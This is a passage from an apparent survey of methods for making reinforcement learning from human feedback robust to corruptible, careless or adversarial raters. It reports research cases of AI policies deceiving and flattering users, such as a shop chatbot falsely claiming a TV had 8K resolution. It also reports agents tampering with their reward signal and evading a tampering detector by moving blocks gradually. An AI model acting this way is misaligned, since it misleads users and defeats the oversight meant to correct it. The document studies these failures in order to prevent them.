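The step size η determines how quickly inaccurate labelers lose influence. Because the error is squared, labelers best keep their weight by reporting what they believe. A labeler who believes that a response is better with probability 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, but 0.30 if they exaggerate to 1.

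With five labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended step size is about 0.12. A labeler with an average squared error of 0.05 ends up with about 11 times the weight of one with an error of 0.25. Hao and Duan prove that total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. For five labelers, their bound on regret is 0.27 per round after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. In their simulations, which generated both the labelers and the truth at random, regret per round fell over time, as predicted.

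The proof of honesty holds only for labelers who want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labelers are more likely to care about the final policy. A labeler who does could grade accurately for months, then use the accumulated weight to give a false grade more influence on a question that matters to them.

Weighting by past accuracy could also reduce the influence of corruptible raters, since it penalises wrong grades whether or not they are sincere. But a corruptible rater may have an excellent record until the policy learns how to flatter them. Also, if the developer judges accuracy by whether customers liked the response, and customers like flattery, the raters who reward flattery gain weight.

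In the follow-up, the truth comes from sources such as road sensors, which later show whether traffic was congested. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. Most conversations where someone asks a chatbot for advice don't have one either.

When nobody can observe the truth, developers could pay raters to report honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to *peer prediction*, a family of methods that set payments so that raters do best by reporting their real opinions. These payments wouldn't change a corruptible rater's grade, because that grade is already their real opinion.

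### Wrong labels without a motive

Some raters are malicious, careless or fooled, and incentives may not affect them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) makes no assumption about why a label is wrong. Its method adds a correction term to each comparison in the Bradley-Terry model and penalises large corrections. When a label strongly contradicts the rest of the data, the correction accounts for most of the disagreement, so the label has less effect on the reward model.

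This method outperformed standard training in 26 of 27 tests on simulated robots, with labels corrupted in various ways. But its guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. If a fixed 2 per cent of raters always mislabel flattering responses, the number of wrong labels grows as fast as the dataset, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The method also treats every label separately and doesn't use the fact that the wrong ones come from the same people.

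### A few trusted ratings

A median fails once more than half of the raters are unreliable. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that a developer can still find most of the good items by rating a few items personally. This works even if the unreliable raters collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. Such raters could be paid reviewers on a shopping site as well as labelers.

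Without trusted ratings, the task is impossible when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. The unreliable raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of grades but shuffle which items receive them. The data would then contain two equally consistent groups with different favourites, and there would be no way to tell which was honest.

The solution relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are better. If at least 20 per cent of raters are reliable, they form one of at most five separate groups of that size or larger. The developer compares each group's favourites with a few trusted ratings and keeps the group that agrees with them best.

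In practice, each rater sees only a few items, and two raters may have none in common. The algorithm therefore first estimates the list of items each rater would put at the top, assuming that many raters have similar lists. It also caps every list at the same length. Otherwise, a spammer who gave the highest grade to half of all items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave it to a tenth.

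The number of ratings needed per person does not depend on how many raters or items there are, provided both grow together. Let h be the share of reliable raters, b the share of items the developer wants to keep, and t the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants, each rater has to supply 1/(b h³ t⁴) ratings, and the developer has to supply

$$\frac{\log(1/(h\,b\,t))}{b\,t^2}$$

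With h = 0.2, b = 0.1 and t = 0.1, the theorem requires about 6,200 trusted ratings and 12.5 million ratings from every rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the second requirement is probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows that recovery is possible and how the number of ratings needed grows, but it isn't a practical method as it stands.

Trusted ratings work as well against corruptible raters as against liars, provided the same responses don't fool the developer. The trusted ratings must also cover enough manipulative responses to tell corruptible raters from reliable ones, which a small random sample may not do if such responses are rare. The proof requires reliable raters to make independent errors, so it doesn't cover cases where all the raters are tired or have the same misleading instructions.

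### When trimming is the best rule

A developer with only one set of grades and no trusted ratings can still trim. Guo and Kong (2024) ask in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* when trimming is the best choice. They consider a question with two possible answers, such as whether a response is correct. Each honest expert votes yes or no and is right with a known probability. Adversarial experts know the truth, see the honest votes and coordinate their own.

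The developer wants a combined estimate that, even in the worst case, is on average not much further from the truth than the estimate of someone who sees only the honest votes and knows how they are related. When the adversaries' share is small enough, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops as many votes at each end as there are adversaries. Suppose two of ten experts are adversarial and seven of the ten vote yes. Dropping two yes votes and two no votes leaves five yes votes out of six, so the combined estimate is about 0.83.

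The share of adversarial experts that a rule can tolerate depends on how accurate the honest experts are. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right 80 per cent of the time, the limit from Guo and Kong's formula is 37.5 per cent. If honest experts are right only 60 per cent of the time, the limit is 16.7 per cent. Above these limits, the best rule ignores the experts.

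Even optimal trimming leaves some regret. With 80 per cent accuracy, the worst-case regret is 0.20 with no adversaries, 0.27 when they make up a fifth of the panel, and 0.50 at the limit, which is no better than guessing. Adding experts doesn't help if the adversaries' share stays the same. Regret remains even without adversaries because honest experts may all make the same mistakes, a possibility that Steinhardt and colleagues' proof rules out.

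A developer who doesn't know the number of adversaries has to guess how much to trim. For 20 adversaries among 100 experts, dropping 20 votes at each end gives the regret of 0.27. Dropping ten or 30 instead raises it to about 0.32 in both cases. (For too little trimming, this corrects a reversed sign in the paper's formula.)

If the developer instead measures error as squared distance from the truth, plain trimming is no longer optimal. The best rule gives more cautious estimates and never reaches complete certainty, but to use it, the developer has to know the experts' accuracy and how common each answer is. Guo and Kong tested this rule on 100 image classifiers, adding adversaries that always contradicted the majority. It beat the mean and a majority vote, although the majority vote came close because each classifier was right about 85 per cent of the time.

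The theorem holds however adversaries vote, so it also covers honest raters whom a policy has fooled, as long as their share stays below the limit. It applies most naturally to questions with a right answer, such as whether a program works.

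## Proposals about who should grade a response

If only the recipient grades each response, there is just one grade per response, so no aggregation rule can stop the policy from targeting corruptible raters. To prevent this, a developer has to change who grades, when they grade, or which response they grade.

### A fresh panel for every response

Gupta argues that a policy gains nothing from targeting if responses are graded by the fresh panels he proposes, which are drawn from the people who might have sent the same query. Suppose a user's stored profile describes him as gullible, and his message says only "Should I go to the casino tonight?" If the policy encourages him, its reward depends on how other people who ask that question would grade the encouragement, and his gullibility doesn't affect who is on the panel.

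This works when the user's profile reveals that he is corruptible but his query doesn't. But suppose he writes: "Only you understand me. Tell me I'm right to bet the rent." If 2 per cent of all users are corruptible and such a message is 100 times as common among them as among others, 67 per cent of the people who send it are corruptible. With the grades used earlier (encouragement gets 1.0 from corruptible raters and 0.30 from the rest, and honest advice gets 0.70), a panel drawn from these people gives encouragement a mean grade of 0.77. The 10 per cent trimmed mean is 0.80 and the median is 1.0. The robust rules make things worse here because they suppress the minority, which on this panel is the faithful raters.

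Gupta acknowledges that trimming fails when too many panel members are corruptible, but says fresh panels keep the corruptible share low by design. They only keep it equal to the share among people who send that query. This matters in practice because Williams and colleagues' policy could identify corruptible users from the opening message alone.

A developer can prevent this exploitation by drawing the panel from all users, because the encouragement would then lower the policy's reward even if that reward is the plain mean of the grades. The policy could know everything about the user, as long as nothing it knows or does affects who grades the response.

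The drawback is a loss of personalisation. Suppose 100 raters judge answers to "What should I cook tonight?" by how much they would like the answer themselves. Ninety eat meat and value roast chicken at 0.8 and lentil curry at 0.5, while ten are vegetarian and value the chicken at 0 and the curry at 0.8. Chicken averages 0.72 and curry 0.53, so the policy learns to recommend chicken even to users whose profiles say they are vegetarian. This isn't a mistake by Gupta's standard, because his target is the average benefit to everyone who sends the query, whatever their profiles say.

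Raters could instead read the user's profile and judge the answer on the user's behalf. A developer can choose raters at random and still tell them everything relevant. But strangers would then read about people's debts, illnesses and marriages, and would have to guess what would help. Simulated raters would spare users that exposure, but they could share errors, as panels of AI judges do.

A fresh panel also needs far more grades than a thumbs-up button collects. Under Gupta's theorem, picking the best of eight responses with 10 per cent trimming, a sampling tolerance of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,000 raters per response, or 16,000 grades for one prompt. Only simulated raters could supply that many throughout training.

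### Grading after the consequences

A panel of strangers doesn't help when a response would mislead almost anyone. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters grade a response only after seeing what it led to. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them.

The main experiment used a chatbot for an online shop. The customer is choosing among three products and wants one with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's price and features, but the customer has to ask about the features. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing.

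Meta's Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared the service from pairs of chatbots. With *immediate feedback*, the customer judged the service without knowing how the purchase would turn out. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learned whether the product had the required feature before judging the service. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train each policy.

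They could also calculate the true benefit. It was −1 if the product lacked the feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if a customer paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438, the benefit would be 0.77.

The results below are for a policy with 7 billion parameters. Satisfaction and true benefit both range from −1 to 1.

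| Training and feedback | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A true benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. In one conversation, the policy trained with immediate feedback recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although the listing did not specify the resolution. The policy trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest television that definitely had 8K resolution.

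Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Both were versions of an 8-billion-parameter model trained using DPO, one with immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
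| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The test covered just ten shopping scenarios with prewritten answers, and participants did not have to live with a bad purchase.

None of the customers could see the products' features, so a new panel would have believed the same false claims. Hindsight corrected the error, but the study doesn't show how hindsight works when only a minority of raters is corruptible.

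The researchers' check of their simulated customer, Llama, against real people does not show that the two would almost always agree. They asked 30 people to compare the chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same one as Llama every time. If Llama agreed with the majority in only 74 per cent of all scenarios, it would still have a one-in-twenty chance of agreeing in all ten. A third of the participants could also have disagreed with Llama every time without changing the result, because the comparison was with the majority.

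### When a response can fool the simulator

Hindsight works only if the policy's sole way to influence the simulated outcome is to change what really happens. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator is safe as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. This is easy in the shop, because the outcome depends on which television the customer bought, not on how the chatbot described it.

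An experiment with a weaker simulator supports them. When the policy's original 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, the true benefit after reinforcement learning was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the 70-billion-parameter simulator. This shows that the method tolerates some inaccuracy in the simulator, but not that it would tolerate a simulator the policy can persuade.

For most advice, the simulator needs the response as input. If someone asks for help with a letter to an estranged brother, for example, the outcome depends on the letter. A policy could learn to write letters that the simulator predicts will work but that real brothers would find manipulative. Gupta's main theorem rules this out by assuming that simulated outcomes earn the right grade on average for faithful users.

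He later allows the average grade to be wrong by up to η, so the better response needs an extra lead of 2η to be sure of winning. For example, if one response is truly better by 0.10, but the simulator grades it 0.06 too low and the other 0.06 too high, the worse response wins by 0.02. Adding simulated users doesn't help if they all rely on the same simulator.

The policy can also exploit information that partial hindsight doesn't reveal. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two products definitely have them, at $950 and $770. The policy trained with partial hindsight says that the $950 one is the only suitable choice. The customer buys it and later learns that it does have adjustable racks, so the policy isn't penalized for leaving out the cheaper one.

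A customer who buys nothing gets no further information, so a model that talks someone out of a purchase could avoid being graded with hindsight, much as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot escaped its judge. Liang and colleagues also tried *oracle hindsight*, which reveals everything about the options, and found that satisfaction matched true benefit more closely. Outside a simulated shop, though, people rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out.

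Harm can also arrive after the grade. Suppose that the benefit or harm at each future step counts for 90 per cent as much as at the step before, and that the best and worst values at any one step differ by 1. By Liang and colleagues' formula, whatever happens after the simulation stops can change a response's lead by at most

$$\frac{0.9^{\,N+1}}{1-0.9}$$

where N is the number of steps the rater sees. This is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. If a dependence on flattery takes months to do harm, a week of simulated life will miss most of it. The formula also assumes that raters judge well what they have seen, so hindsight doesn't help with a user who stays grateful for harmful advice.

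Each comparison requires simulated conversations, decisions and outcomes, and producing the full dataset took more than two days of computing. The team's simulated customer also doesn't reflect differences between users. They suggest adding models of individual users, because the same outcome can matter more to a cautious person than to a relaxed one. But an accurate model of a corruptible user would also reproduce the high grades that user gives to flattery.

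### Checking a reward from somewhere else

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may be wrong. Each *state*, or situation, has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only a reading, which in some states is *corrupt*, meaning that it differs from the true reward. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then always shows 1. A user who presses thumbs-up whenever a chatbot flatters them is comparable to the faulty sensor.

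Everitt and colleagues prove that if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, every agent has a worst-case loss at least half as large as the worst possible agent's. Suppose a robot's reward sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes a cake. If the readings are correct, the robot should stay in the shower. But the same readings could come from a world where each true reward is 1 minus the reading, so the shower is worth 0 and baking is worth 0.4. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and the best behavior in one is the worst in the other. A policy that learns only from thumbs-up presses has the same problem, because the press looks the same whether the response helped the user or just flattered them.

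Everitt and colleagues show that in some environments an agent can lose almost everything even if it knows that only a few states are corrupt and treats readings as evidence about the true reward instead of simply maximising them. With ten states, its average loss is 0.9 per step. In their example, a robot learns about the shower only while it is in the shower, so no other reading can contradict the false one. Recipient grading has the same flaw, because the only report on a flattering response comes from the person it flattered.

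The remedy is to let the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could return to the laboratory, where its sensors are known to work, and ask a supervisor about the shower. It could also learn from stories that describe the situation. One report from a state known to be safe is enough. If no state is known to be safe but at most q are corrupt, the agent needs reports from more than 2q states, so that the correct reports form a majority. For example, if up to two states are corrupt, it needs reports from five.

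This proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on what it is about. That is reasonable for a wet sensor, which can't affect a conversation in the kitchen. But a fluent wrong answer can fool a second reader as well as the first, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators showed. The proof also requires all correct reports to agree, but people with different needs can truthfully give different grades.

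To cross-check a chatbot, a developer would need reviewers whom its responses can't fool, perhaps because the reviewers have more time or can check the facts. The chatbot must not be able to influence these reviewers or choose which conversations they see. Their time is expensive, and they have to read private conversations to judge whether personal advice was good.

### Choosing at random among the better options

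When no second source is available, Everitt and colleagues recommend *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent chooses at random among the options with high readings instead of choosing the one with the highest. This helps when many options are good and few are corrupt.

In their simplest case, the agent can stay in any state it likes, and for any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a true reward above δ. It chooses at random among states with readings of at least δ. If a fraction f of all states is corrupt and worth nothing, the chance of choosing one of them is at most f/(1 − δ). The expected true reward is therefore at least

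$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, where f is the fraction of states that are corrupt. It guarantees a reward of (1 − √f)². Compared with a perfect agent, the agent loses at most 0.06 if 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, and at most 0.26 if 2 per cent are. An agent that always chooses the highest reading could lose everything, because a corrupt state may have that reading.

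The longer version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* includes a test in a small grid world with one corrupt tile and up to four good ones. A standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, while the quantilising agent often settled on a good one.

Applying this to a chatbot is harder. If the 50 highest-graded responses are 50 ways of telling a gambler to keep playing, a random choice among them still tells the gambler to keep playing. The same paper notes that, in general, many routes can lead to one corrupt state, so the agent has to choose among policies that earn their rewards in different states. Its solution requires the agent to evaluate every possible policy, which the researchers say is impractical.

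Quantilisation needs no extra raters or private information, and it doesn't restrict what the policy may know about users. But even when all the grades are right, users get one of the better responses, not necessarily the best. It also protects users only on average. A policy that is honest with 98 per cent of users and manipulates the other 2 per cent earns most of its reward honestly, so it could easily be among the policies the agent chooses from.

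### Grading a response that nobody received

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action that an agent takes from the action that a supervisor grades. The supervisor's grade, called *approval*, takes an action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs to maximise only its next grade. Each training step works as follows:

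1. The policy draws two actions independently for the same situation.
2. The agent carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor grades the other, called the *query*.
4. Training makes the query more or less probable according to its grade, and doesn't reinforce the action that the agent carried out.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a grade of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to the next grade. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the grade is for a separate query and the agent tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 5 points on average to the grade for either query, so working earns 6 and tampering earns 5. This restores the correct one-point difference, even though the supervisor doesn't know about the tampering.

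The proof is equally short. If c is the amount that tampering adds and k is the query, tampering changes the average training update by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\right] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(k)\right] = 0$$

The first step holds because the agent draws the two actions independently, and the second because the average of ∇ log π over a policy's own choices is always zero. Tampering can still make individual updates noisier.

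The team tested this in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the game represented the feedback, so the agent could change its own reward by moving a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than ten points.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
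| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| A reward the agent couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling cut tampering from 18 to 6 per cent, the same rate as for an agent with no incentive to tamper. A version based on a different learning algorithm cut it from 26 to 12 per cent. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector didn't recognise.

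Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval at all. But the supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so it could estimate how good each action was. Nobody who grades a chatbot has that advantage. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could grade, although Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

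They did not test language models. A chatbot version might send the user one reply and ask them to grade another, written separately for the same message. If months of flattery had made the user add two points to every grade, the extra points would cancel out. This could help in a setting like Williams and colleagues' action-advice environment, where a risky choice that turned out well could raise the user's later grades.

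The cancellation is exact only if every grade rises by the same amount. On a scale that ends at 10, two extra points turn grades of 5 and 9 into 7 and 10, which reduces the difference from four points to three. If flattery pushes every grade up to 10, the grades contain no information.

Decoupling also fails when the graded reply is flattering, because the rater has to read a reply to grade it. Uesato and colleagues call an action that raises the feedback about itself "self-aggrandizing", and their proof excludes such actions. They suspect the method could still work if these actions are rare enough at every step, but they have not proved it. The policy may have information identifying the rater, so if a corruptible user grades the unsent reply, the policy can still get a higher grade by writing what that user likes to hear. The only requirement on the sent reply is that it not affect which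 reply the user grades next or how that reply compares with others.

The policy can still be personalised, because users can grade replies to their own messages. A second reply is easy to generate but harder to judge, because nobody has acted on it and the rater has to imagine what would have happened. Hindsight grading is meant to spare raters that kind of prediction. A developer could combine the two methods by simulating the consequences of the unsent reply, but only if the policy cannot produce replies that exploit the simulator's errors.
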